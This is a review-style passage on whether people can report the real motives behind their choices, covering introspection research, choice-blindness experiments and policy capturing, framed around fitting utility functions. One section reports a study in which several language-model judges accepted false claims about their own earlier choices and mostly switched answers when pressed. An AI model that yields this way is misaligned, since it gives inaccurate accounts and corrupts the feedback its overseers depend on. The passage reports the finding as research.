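Readers knew what had affected their judgments of intelligence, and the outsiders knew it equally well. The outsiders' predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Both groups did badly on the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to the culture having clear rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence but much vaguer ones about what makes a person likeable. They conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess based on a general description of the situation.

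### Which motives the theory expects people to report well

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a tenant explaining her choice of flat should accurately report the influence of rent, floor area and commute, because these are printed in the listing and everybody knows they matter. She should be bad at recognising the effect of the order in which she saw the flats, or of how small this one looked after the previous one. She is also likely to overlook the agent's tone of voice, or something that didn't happen, such as a neighbour saying hello. People look for causes as large as their effects, so she may miss a trivial cause of a big decision. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of insomniacs who blamed the stress of their lives and ignored an overheated bedroom.

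Asking people about a motive may reveal little even when they report it accurately. If the tenant names floor area because people generally think it matters, her answer is no more useful than the salad buyer's "health" when the buyer would have said that whatever her motive. People who share a theory about what matters in a choice tend to give similar reports even when their motives differ.

But Nisbett and Wilson grant that people have private knowledge. A person knows what she was paying attention to, what she feels, how she evaluates things and what she plans to do. She may also know of a reaction peculiar to her, such as loathing strangers who slap her on the back. This knowledge will sometimes let her explain her own behaviour better than an outsider could. A tenant who says she wanted to be near the hospital where her mother is having treatment is reporting a plan, and an outsider could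 not have got that answer from a shared theory about flats. Plans and evaluations are also the most important things for a utility function to represent. However, a vivid private thought may have had no influence on the choice, and then an outsider who doesn't know about it might explain the choice better.

### Whether the experiments tested self-knowledge fairly

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had put their claim in a form that no evidence could refute. The objection has some merit, because Nisbett and Wilson attribute an accurate report to a shared theory that happened to fit. Their comparison with outsiders seems to provide a real test, since participants could be more accurate than the outsiders, but they can attribute that result to private knowledge. The dispute matters little for forecasting choices. If the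 tenant gives a correct and informative answer, an analyst doesn't need to know whether she looked inward or worked it out.

Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job-application study, they found clear evidence that readers had access to their own mental processes. This disagreement is easier to understand because each woman read only one version of the file, so the experimenters couldn't measure how the spilled coffee had affected any single reader. They could only compare the difference between the two groups' average ratings with the average of what the readers reported.

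Averages of this kind can hide whether people know how a cause affected them. Suppose the coffee makes half of the readers like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less, so that the average effect is zero. The average report will also be zero if every reader describes her own reaction correctly, and it will still be zero if every reader gets only the direction wrong.

Each correlation in the table is also calculated from only five features. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.14 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Nisbett and Wilson describe the accuracy of reports about liking, sympathy and flexibility as literally nil, but five points are far too few to establish that. For the same reason, the study can't show that outsiders did as well as the readers, although the very high agreement between the two groups suggests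 they drew on similar ideas.

Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that means participants cannot observe them. Ericsson and Simon (1980) make a related point about comparisons between groups in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argue that people can report what they were attending to, because it was in short-term memory, but have to infer anything else. A man who took part in one version of an experiment cannot remember why he behaved differently from people in the other version, because he never compared himself with them.

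Ericsson and Simon also object to the questions. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson review, participants took a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling hands. They then tolerated four times as much electric current as people who could attribute those symptoms only to the shocks. An interviewer told them that they had taken more than average and asked why they supposed that was. One typical answer was that the man had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. Ericsson and Simon say that such a question does not make clear that people should answer from memory, and that people who are asked what they suppose will naturally speculate.

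The wording probably explains the story about radios, but it doesn't explain the answers to the interviewer's later questions. The interviewer then asked whether participants had thought about the pill during the shocks, or whether it had occurred to them that the pill was causing their symptoms. Only 3 of the 12 said they had made that connection.

More direct questions can also produce errors. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. The pairs raised the rate of answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20%. When asked why they gave that answer, students mentioned the box or what their mothers used. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some words nobody claimed to have been influenced, and for others more than twice as many students claimed it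 as the pairs could have affected. If an analyst asks the tenant "Was it the commute?", a yes may therefore be very weak evidence that it was.

### Whether people had forgotten their reasons

Ericsson and Simon think that in most of the studies, researchers asked people for their reasons too late, after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. Nisbett and Wilson say they asked almost immediately, often within seconds. They are clearly right about the stocking study, where the interviewer asked for a reason as soon as the shopper announced a choice. Ericsson and Simon's objection is stronger for the job-application study, where readers made four judgments about a long file before explaining any of them.

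Both sides agree that delay makes reports worse, and one experiment suggests how much worse. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of pupils to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups, each of which included a confederate who had prepared arguments against the others' view. Most of the students who had favoured busing opposed it after the discussion. They were then asked to recall their original opinions and warned that the experimenters had them on file, but they remembered having opposed busing all along. Similarly, if an analyst asks the tenant in June why she chose a flat in January, her answer may reflect the values she holds in June.

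Ericsson and Simon also point to a neglected detail of Maier's experiment. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. The people who left it out all said the answer had come to them in a single step, so they may have had no intermediate thought to remember. This fits Ericsson and Simon's account well, but it doesn't explain why people who saw the useless hint credited it, which looks much more like a judgment of plausibility.

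Ericsson and Simon cite experiments in which reports and behaviour agree almost perfectly. In one, people sorting cards gave reasons that matched where they put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. The reasons were simple rules that the participants were holding in mind as they sorted. Ericsson and Simon are less confident about motives, which they list among the things that people may be unable to report directly, or at all. They would advise the tenant to think aloud while she compares the flats. The analyst would then have a record of what she attended to, but would still have to infer her motive from it. The analyst could conclude little from her silence about an attribute, because spoken thoughts are more reliable for what they contain than for what they omit.

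### Whether the shoppers were wrong about the stockings

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), set four conditions for a fair test of whether people know what influenced them. Irrelevant influences, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the answers. Researchers should ask about information the person used, and ask during the decision or right after it. They should also give people the same cues when they report as they had when they chose.

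Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings study fails the second condition, an objection they credit to Smith and Miller. Shoppers usually examined the pairs one at a time from left to right. If a shopper compared each new pair with the one before and preferred the new one unless it seemed worse, she would end up choosing the last pair on the right, because the stockings were identical. Position would then affect only the order of inspection, and a shopper who said she was judging quality would be telling the truth. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, where nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

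This is plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers might be holding out for the garments they saw later. But it is a guess, because nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way. Even if it is right, the shoppers held a false belief, since the stockings they picked were no better than the rest. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on a related ground, arguing that sceptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that failing to identify the causes doesn't show that people are wrong about the process.

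The distinction is useful for fitting a utility function. An analyst who had only the shoppers' choices and the layout of the table would infer a strong taste for things on the right. The shoppers' answers count against that reading, because they wanted good stockings and were astonished by the idea that position could matter. Position therefore belongs in the planner and quality in the utility function. Hubacher Haerle's defence of self-knowledge allowed for both causes to be real. Here the shopper's explanation helps the analyst sort them, although it leaves out the one that decided which pair she took.

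Newell and Shanks also report that the timing and form of the question can change how much self-knowledge people appear to have. In one study, participants learned to predict job candidates' suitability from test scores. They rated each test's relevance only after 40 further trials without feedback, and in two of three tasks their ratings did not distinguish useful tests from useless ones. David Lagnado and colleagues instead asked people on every trial how much they had relied on each piece of information. These ratings agreed closely with the weights fitted to the same people's predictions, and in an additional experiment, asking did not change people's accuracy. The tasks differed in other ways, so timing may not fully explain the different results.

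People seem to find it easier to recognize how they make decisions than to describe it. Clare Harries and colleagues gave general practitioners twelve charts, each showing how much weight a different doctor had given to facts about a patient when prescribing. The doctors chose the three that seemed most like their own practice. Ten months after making the original decisions, 48% included their own chart, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

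Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review. They also cite three later studies in which people explained their own responses better than outsiders could, which counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that both groups should be equally accurate. Adair and Spinner had already argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that similar answers from participants and outsiders are ambiguous evidence, because two people can reach the same correct answer through different reasoning. More recent experiments have improved the comparison by showing outsiders the same choices.

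### What happened when others repeated the work

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no programme of experiments was continuing its work. Their own paper was about choice blindness. One partial replication, however, changes how the job-application study should be interpreted.

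Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, gave 96 business students a similar file, varying the academic record, the spilled coffee and the car accident. They told half of the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel manager would, and the other half to remember as many details as they could. All the students then rated her on the same four qualities, and those who had seen a given detail said how it had affected them.

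For students who had formed an impression, the influences they reported correlated at only 0.25 with the real ones. For those who had memorised the details, the correlation was 0.97. The two groups gave much the same explanations, which correlated at 0.85, but they had judged the applicant in different ways. Beauvois and Cambon think that students who form an impression draw small conclusions as they read and lose track of the facts behind them. In their view, students who have memorised the facts have to make up their minds at the end by applying their theories about what should matter, and their explanations are accurate because those theories produced the judgments.

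If this is right, how far an analyst can trust a person's reasons depends on how that person decides. A tenant who compares the details of six flats should explain her choice better than one who falls for a flat as she walks through it. The evidence is thin, though. The correlations come from twelve pairs of group averages, a weakness they share with the original study, and judging a stranger's character is different from choosing a home.

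Two French studies that Beauvois and Cambon describe also had opposite results. Both used a questionnaire on how far people see themselves as responsible for what happens to them. Teachers who said they had ignored a pupil's answers were the ones whose evaluations followed those answers most closely, while teachers who said they had relied on them showed no such tendency. Among business executives assessing a job applicant, those who said they had considered the answers were the ones who favoured applicants who saw themselves as responsible. These reports were misleading among the teachers but accurate among the executives, so an analyst cannot assume that an error rate measured in one setting holds in another.

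### Missing an influence and knowing a weight

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They add that they were bad at predicting which features would have an effect, no better than their participants. Even so, they were looking for influences that people would miss or imagine, such as a garment's position on a table or a noise in the corridor. A high error rate for features chosen this way is weak evidence of how often people are wrong about the influence of rent or commuting time. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that their participants may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

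A shopper in the stocking experiment could know nothing about the effect of position and still be correct in saying that quality matters most to her. Because the pairs were identical, the shoppers' choices could not reveal how much any of them cared about quality. Under the choice formula, a four-to-one preference for the right-hand pair corresponds to a utility difference of about 1.4. Suppose a shopper now chooses between two pairs, and the better quality of the left-hand pair adds 3 to its utility for her. She would take it 95% of the time if position had no effect, and 83% of the time if being on the right still added 1.4 to the other pair's utility.

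The analyst can account for position without her report, because the record shows where the stockings lay. The analyst can add position to the planner, or shuffle the display so that its effect averages out. But the analyst does need her to report the size of that 3 compared with her weight on price, and the experiments on unnoticed causes never measured anyone's knowledge of such a ratio. To measure it, a researcher has to vary the attributes that people attend to, fit weights to each person's choices, and compare those weights with the ones the person reports.

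## Experiments that swap the choice or instruct people to give reasons

The stocking and job-application studies compared groups of people, so they could not show that any one person's explanation was false. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden tested individual explanations by letting someone choose between two things, secretly replacing the chosen one with the other, and then asking for the reasons. If a man points to a photograph of a blonde woman, receives one of a dark-haired woman and says he chose her for her dark hair, his explanation can't be true.

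Other experiments have some people write down reasons before they choose, without swapping the choice. These matter for the proposal because an analyst who collects annotated choices has to ask for reasons repeatedly. If asking changes what people prefer, the analyst will be fitting a utility function to preferences that the questions helped create.

### Swapping faces, jams and moral opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand and a hidden second card to give people the face they had rejected, and they immediately had to explain why they had chosen it.

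People noticed the swap at the time on 46 of 354 trials (13%). Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and invited anyone who had felt something was wrong to pick out the switched faces. Counting these later claims raised the figure only to 26%. People who could take as long as they liked noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a switch.

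Faces might be a special case, because people may take them in as a whole and find them hard to describe. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, therefore had 180 supermarket shoppers compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell, then sample their favourite again and explain the choice. For either the jam or the tea, each jar had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, and an experimenter quietly turned it over so that shoppers sampled the product they had rejected. About 14% of shoppers objected straight away. The total rises to about a third with those who later claimed to have noticed and those who only remarked that the sample now seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter. Even for swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and one that smelled of Pernod, no more than half of shoppers detected the change.

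Shoppers who expected to take home the product they chose were no better at detecting swaps. For tea, they detected 20% of swaps, compared with 46% for shoppers who expected nothing. Expecting a gift made no difference for jam.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and half rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. When people turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.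 The experimenter had them read two of the reversed statements aloud and explain their ratings.

The table shows how often people noticed in each experiment.

| Item swapped | Noticed at once | Noticed by any measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | 26% |
| Jams | 14% | 33% |
| Teas | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Moral issues in the news | 49% | 50% |

People noticed more reversals of opinions they had rated near the ends of the scale, though they still missed almost a third of those rated 1 or 9. Shoppers who noticed a jam swap had a stronger preference between the two jams than those who missed it, but the tea trials did not show this difference. People therefore seem somewhat more likely to miss a swap or reversal when they hardly prefer one option to the other. The researchers had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so many of those choices were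 probably close, with d near zero in the choice formula. It is less surprising that someone with almost no preference can argue for either side.

The rates also depend on people having no reason to be suspicious. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

### What people said about choices they had not made

In the face study, raters compared explanations of swapped and unswapped choices without knowing which were which. People explaining a swapped choice were no more likely to be lost for words or to laugh. They sounded just as certain and emotionally engaged, and they gave as much detail. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of these explanations. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, confabulation could be the norm and that truthful explanation could be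 what needs arguing for.

However, the explanations were very short, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "She has a nice smile and kind eyes". Remarks that brief leave little room for true and false reasons to sound different.

The raters learned more from the content of the explanations. Some people mentioned a feature that only the face in the photograph they were holding had, so they could not have been describing the face they had chosen. Others did describe the face they had chosen. For example, one person holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled. An answer like "she has a nice face" could apply to either photograph.

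People gave more elaborate explanations in the moral survey. Three raters read transcripts with any mention of the rating's direction removed, and judged where each speaker stood on the nine-point scale. Their judgments correlated at 0.71 with the reversed rating when people had missed a reversal, and at 0.59 with the real rating for unaltered statements. People therefore argued for the new position about as strongly as the altered rating implied, rather than just agreeing vaguely with whatever was on the page. Of all participants, 53% argued unequivocally against their original opinion at least once.

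People sound equally sure whether or not they made the choice they are explaining, so an analyst should not trust a reason more because it is fluent or confident.

These experiments do not show that people's explanations of their unswapped choices are false. Someone the participants had no reason to distrust gave them false information about what they had chosen. Suppose a tenant takes flat A for its size, and the agent sends her the papers for flat B with a note congratulating her on her choice. She might look through the papers and say she wanted the shorter commute. This shows that she can be misled about which flat she took, but if the agent had sent the right papers and she had said "I wanted the space", that could still have been true. Checking it would require separate evidence of why she chose flat A. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which explanations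 of unswapped choices were real and which were invented.

A weaker worry is that if the tenant can find a reason for B by looking at the papers for B, she may also find her reason for A by looking at the papers for A. Her answer would then name something attractive about A, which the analyst could have found in the listing.

### Whether a guided interview helps people notice

*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the face experiment with 30 students but changed the questioning for some choices. Each student had three choices swapped. For two of them, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked the student to look at it carefully and say why they had chosen it. For the third, the photograph stayed face down during an interview of 17 to 45 minutes, and then the student turned it over.

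The interviewer began by helping the student recall the moment of choosing, including the sound of the question and the sight of the two faces. The interviewer then asked about what had happened, with questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "how did you know that you had made your choice?" The interviewer never asked "why", because Petitmengin and colleagues think the word leads people to give justifications and general beliefs. Whenever a student began giving these, the interviewer brought them back to the moment of choice.

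Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after an interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. Without an interview, they mostly described the faces, using about 200 words on average, while in interviews they used about 2,900 words and also described how they had decided. One student imagined how the woman would react to being greeted, and another held the first face in mind and mentally overlaid it on the second.

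The interviewer knew which trials were swapped, because the same person had swapped the photographs. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewer never suggested what the chosen face looked like, which they could check in the recordings. A harder problem is that the interviewed students spent a long time recalling the face they had chosen before they saw the wrong one, while the other students saw the wrong face within seconds. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of skilled interviewing from the effect of describing a choice before seeing anything misleading. If describing the choice first is enough, an analyst could get much of the benefit with little effort by asking people to say what they chose before showing it to them again.

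The students must have kept a usable memory of the choice, since the interview drew on it. This fits the conclusion in the title of *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that some people detect a swap without reporting it.

Detecting a swap does not show that students know why they chose. A student can remember a face well enough to tell it from another and still be wrong about having chosen it for the mouth. The interviews produced much fuller accounts of how students chose, but nobody checked those accounts against the choices.

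### Swapped answers in AI feedback

AI developers often train language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to these judgments and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The fitting uses the two-option form of the choice formula, with each answer's score as its utility. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a preprint from March 2026, Wu tested whether people who make such judgments notice when someone swaps their choice.

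Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of answers to compare. On four of the 20 trials, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice in writing. People objected on only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for being "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about how bright Lucifer is.

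This was not the typical case. Wu traced each justification to the answer it described.

| Content of the justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this is not the answer the person chose | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the answer the person originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

When people didn't detect the swap, 111 of their justifications were specific enough to match one answer, and 62% of those matched the answer the person had really chosen. This is more encouraging for the proposal than the finding that 91% of swaps went undetected. Even when the wrong answer was shown to them under a heading that labelled it as their choice, people who gave specific reasons more often described their real choice. But more than a third of all the justifications resembled "Good response. I like it", from which an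 analyst could learn nothing about motives. AI models sorted the justifications before a manual check, and Wu accepts that having people rate a sample would make the result more secure.

If we count answers to a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people described the trick in the questionnaire although they had not objected to any swap during the task. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a developer, because someone who notices a swap and says nothing produces the same data as someone who doesn't notice.

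The study is small and has a single author. Participants could not see the two answers side by side while they wrote, and the page did not show whether they were looking at answer A or answer B. Wu notes that professional annotation sites often keep both answers in view, so annotators there may notice more swaps. Most annotators only click on an answer, so asking participants for a justification could also have made them more or less likely to notice a swap.

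More importantly, nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation work, so the original click stays on record. The experiment shows that a written justification is a poor check on whether that record is right, but it doesn't show that 91%, or any other share, of such judgments are wrong. A more direct reason to doubt the clicks themselves is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

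Wu also tested 15 language models as possible replacements for human judges. Each model chose an answer and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models almost never accepted this, while the other six did so on between 4% and 33% of trials. But the models could still see their earlier explanations in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting the false claim on 1.5% of trials to 52%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

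Most models switched to the other answer when the message correctly stated their choice but said the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. The median switch rate was 91%. Newer models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that an AI judge's stated reasons are more reliable than a person's.

### How much damage wrong choices do

Wu deliberately reversed some of about 160,000 recorded comparisons to test how unreliable choices affect a reward model trained on them. Wu measured the damage by the average gap between the scores the model gave to the preferred and rejected answers, using comparisons it had not seen in training. The gap halved when about 16% of the training comparisons were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion.

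The damage barely showed up in the usual test of a reward model, which is how often it scores the preferred answer higher in new comparisons. For the smaller model, this accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of comparisons reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

The choice formula helps explain this. The tenant with a d of 0.6 chooses flat A 65% of the time. If a clerk records the wrong flat at random for one choice in five, A will appear in 59% of the records, and the fitted d will fall to about 0.35. The analyst will still rank A above B, because random errors make the tenant look less consistent but do not reverse her apparent preference unless they affect more than half of the records.

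Errors do more harm when they are concentrated on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps in score, the smaller model disagreed with the undamaged one on 40% of new comparisons. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps produced 23% disagreement. The 40% figure is close to the 44% produced by reversing half of all the comparisons at random, which leaves no information.

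This probably overstates the danger. Wu reversed all the close calls, but an annotator who couldn't tell which answer was better would get only about half of them wrong. Wu's link to choice blindness also depends on close calls being the easiest to swap, which the preprint shows only for the AI judges, not for the 50 people. The moral survey and the jam trials are better evidence that this is true of people, though neither is strong.

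If it does hold, it complicates the proposal. An analyst can often learn the most about a person's trade-offs from close calls, because they show how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another. But these may also be the choices for which people can most easily invent reasons.

### Whether swaps change later preferences

Accepting a swapped choice can affect what people want afterwards. Wu cites experiments in which swapped face choices carried over into later choices, and others in which reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. Grassi and colleagues cite distorted memories as another reported effect. It is less clear how long the changes last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) point out that the increased liking for swapped options had appeared within seconds of the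 choice.

Hall and colleagues think that people in the moral survey may have persuaded themselves, since the experimenters offered no arguments for either side and all the arguments came from the participants. If so, asking for a reason can help create the preference that the reason is supposed to explain. But a swap also gives people a false belief about what they chose, and that belief could change their preferences without any arguing. Experiments that ask for reasons without deceiving anyone avoid this ambiguity.

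### Giving reasons before choosing

In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Some first analysed why they liked or disliked each one, and their ratings agreed less with those of experts than the ratings of students who had only tasted the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, which here meant evaluations by other students.

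This does not show that giving reasons led anyone to choose worse, since a student who disagrees with an expert about jam may have different tastes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, acknowledge this and instead judge choices by how satisfied people later are with them.

In one experiment, 43 female students looked at five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including two photographs of cats with captions. About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, believing that nobody would read their answers, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The students then rated the posters and chose one to take home as an unexpected gift while the experimenter was out of the room. Of the 21 who had written about their studies, 20 took a painting,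 compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons.

About three weeks later, another experimenter called the students to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, and how much they liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied than the others, although both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to a temporary change in the weight people give to different features. Someone who has to explain a reaction to a painting looks for things that are easy to put into words, and may come up with the dull subject or an unpleasant colour even though neither had much to do with the reaction. These features then count for more in what the person likes and chooses. Weeks later, the usual weights have returned, and the person regrets the choice.

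If this account is right, the regret should come mainly from students who chose a humorous poster because of the exercise. Those students were the least satisfied, but only six of them answered the telephone survey. Students who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than students in the other group who chose one. The sample is too small to show whether giving reasons led people to the wrong poster or made them less happy with any poster.

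If this explanation is right, asking for reasons before choices would still mislead an analyst. Suppose the tenant is deciding between flat C, which is better by 0.5 on a pleasant atmosphere that she can't describe, and flat D, which is better by 0.4 on commute. Her usual weights are 3 on atmosphere and 1 on commute. The difference in utility is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4, or 1.1 in favour of C, and she takes C 75% of the time. Now suppose that listing her reasons temporarily changes the weights to 1 and 2. The difference becomes 0.3 in favour of D, and she takes C only 43% of the time. An analyst who always asks for reasons first will fit the temporary weights. The tenant's statements will agree with her choices, but the forecast will be wrong for choices she makes without being asked for reasons. Wilson and colleagues report that this happened in their earlier work, where the attitudes people expressed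 after analysing their reasons poorly predicted what they later did.

In an earlier study, analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not those of people who knew a lot, apparently because the knowledgeable people thought of reasons that fitted what they already felt. Wilson and colleagues expect analysing reasons to change attitudes mainly when people's feelings and beliefs about something conflict, or when a contrary reason happens to come to mind. It should therefore affect a tenant who has rented six flats less than one looking for her first, and disturb choices based on rent and distance less than choices based on atmosphere. The studies tested students, mostly on jams, posters and courses, so it is uncertain how often analysing reasons would disturb larger decisions.

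### When and how to ask for a motive

In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, people gave reasons before they chose, whereas under the proposal they would give them afterwards. Giving reasons afterwards can't change the choice being explained. But in a series of choices, each explanation comes before the next choice, and people who expect to explain themselves may favour options that are easy to justify. An analyst can measure this effect by asking one group for reasons on a random selection of choices and asking a comparison group for none. If the two groups' fitted weights differ, the questions are changing the choices. David Lagnado's study of trial-by-trial ratings showed that frequent questions are not always disruptive.

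The form of the question probably matters as well. If the tenant thinks aloud, as Ericsson and Simon advise, she voices whatever is already passing through her mind. If she is asked to explain herself, she must also link her thoughts to her choice, and in doing so she might think of considerations that had played no part in it. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best found that people performed tasks about as well while thinking aloud as in silence, but that explaining changed their performance, generally for the better. Even an improvement is a drawback for an analyst who wants to know how the tenant chooses when nobody is asking.

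Recording her thoughts while she compares the flats should therefore disturb her choices less than asking her to list reasons. If Petitmengin and colleagues are right, it is safer to ask her after the choice "What did you look at first?" and "What happened just before you decided?" than "Why did you choose it?" Interviews as long as theirs are impractical for thousands of purchases but feasible for a few important decisions.

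The swapping experiments suggest easier precautions. The analyst can ask the tenant which flat she chose before showing her the details again, then keep both listings in view while she explains. The analyst can also ask her to name a specific feature, and check that the chosen flat has it and the other does not. This check would catch some mistakes about which flat she chose, but it would not show that the feature influenced her choice.

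Wu recommends, among other things, having annotators commit to explicit criteria before they judge. This should make their judgments more consistent and their explanations more accurate, as with the business students who memorised an applicant's file. But it also resembles the procedure that changed which posters people took home. The judgments would follow the criteria people can put into words and reflect less of what they usually respond to but can't express. That may suit a developer who needs people to check answers for factual errors. For a tenant choosing where to live, the analyst would do better to let her choose first and to record any criteria she endorses separately from her choices.

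## Studies that compare reported weights with weights fitted to choices

An analyst can also check the tenant's reported weights against her choices. The analyst shows her many pairs of flats, records which one she takes from each pair, and uses those choices to fit a weight to every attribute. The tenant then says how much each attribute counted, and the analyst compares her figures with the fitted ones. Psychologists have run studies like this since the 1960s. They call the fitting step policy capturing, because a person's policy is the rule they use to turn facts about the options into a judgment.

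Most of the studies report a correlation between the two sets of weights. A correlation doesn't depend on the scale people use, but it can hide serious mistakes. Suppose the tenant's true weights are 2 on size, 1 on commute and 0 on seven other attributes, and she says that size and commute counted equally and nothing else counted. The correlation between her report and her true weights is 0.94, which is so high because she is right about the seven attributes she ignored. Yet believing that size and commute counted equally is the mistake that raised the forecast for a new pair of flats from 62% to 95%.

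### Early studies of experts

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in Standard & Poor's reports. The analysis described precisely how each broker used the factors. Both did a good deal of configural processing, meaning that the importance they gave one factor depended on the level of another. For example, a broker might care about a company's debts only when its sales are falling. A single weight on debt, whether reported or fitted, can't express that rule. Slovic thought the method could give experts some insight into their own processes.

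In 1971 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the existing studies. According to *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978), the literature at that time suggested that reported weights were usually poor. Nisbett and Wilson took this as support for their thesis, although they also called the evidence for at least some correspondence "impressive".

Later researchers have attributed these poor results more to the studies' methods than to the participants. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, point out that the early studies often asked for more than 100 judgments, which probably tired people and pushed them towards basing their decisions on one attribute. They also think the fitted weights were noisy. If so, some people may have scored badly even though they reported their weights correctly, because the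 fitted weights were wrong.

Other researchers asked people to recognise their policies instead of stating them. Reilly and Doherty found, in a short note in 1989 and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), that people could often pick out their own policy from among other people's. In a similar study by Clare Harries, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 doctors did better than chance at finding their own prescribing charts among twelve. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had fitted to their prescriptions.

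In a second study, 30 doctors decided on prescriptions while the researchers recorded which facts about the patient each doctor looked at. The doctors' ratings of how much each fact had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what they had used. The researchers suggest that doctors may know how much they attend to each fact, which fits Ericsson and Simon's account of what people can report. A tenant who opens the floor plan of every flat may therefore say that layout matters a great deal, even if it has hardly ever changed which flat she took.

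### Testing reports against a known rule

When reported and fitted weights disagree, either could be wrong. John and Edwards avoided this problem by teaching people a rule whose weights they had set themselves. Nine students saw 100 imaginary diamonds, each with a score from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carat weight. They guessed the price of each diamond, and a computer then showed them the true price, which it worked out as

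price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500 + a random error

Nobody told the students the rule. After the last diamond, they ranked the four attributes by importance. They then gave the least important one a weight of 10 and chose weights for the others in proportion.

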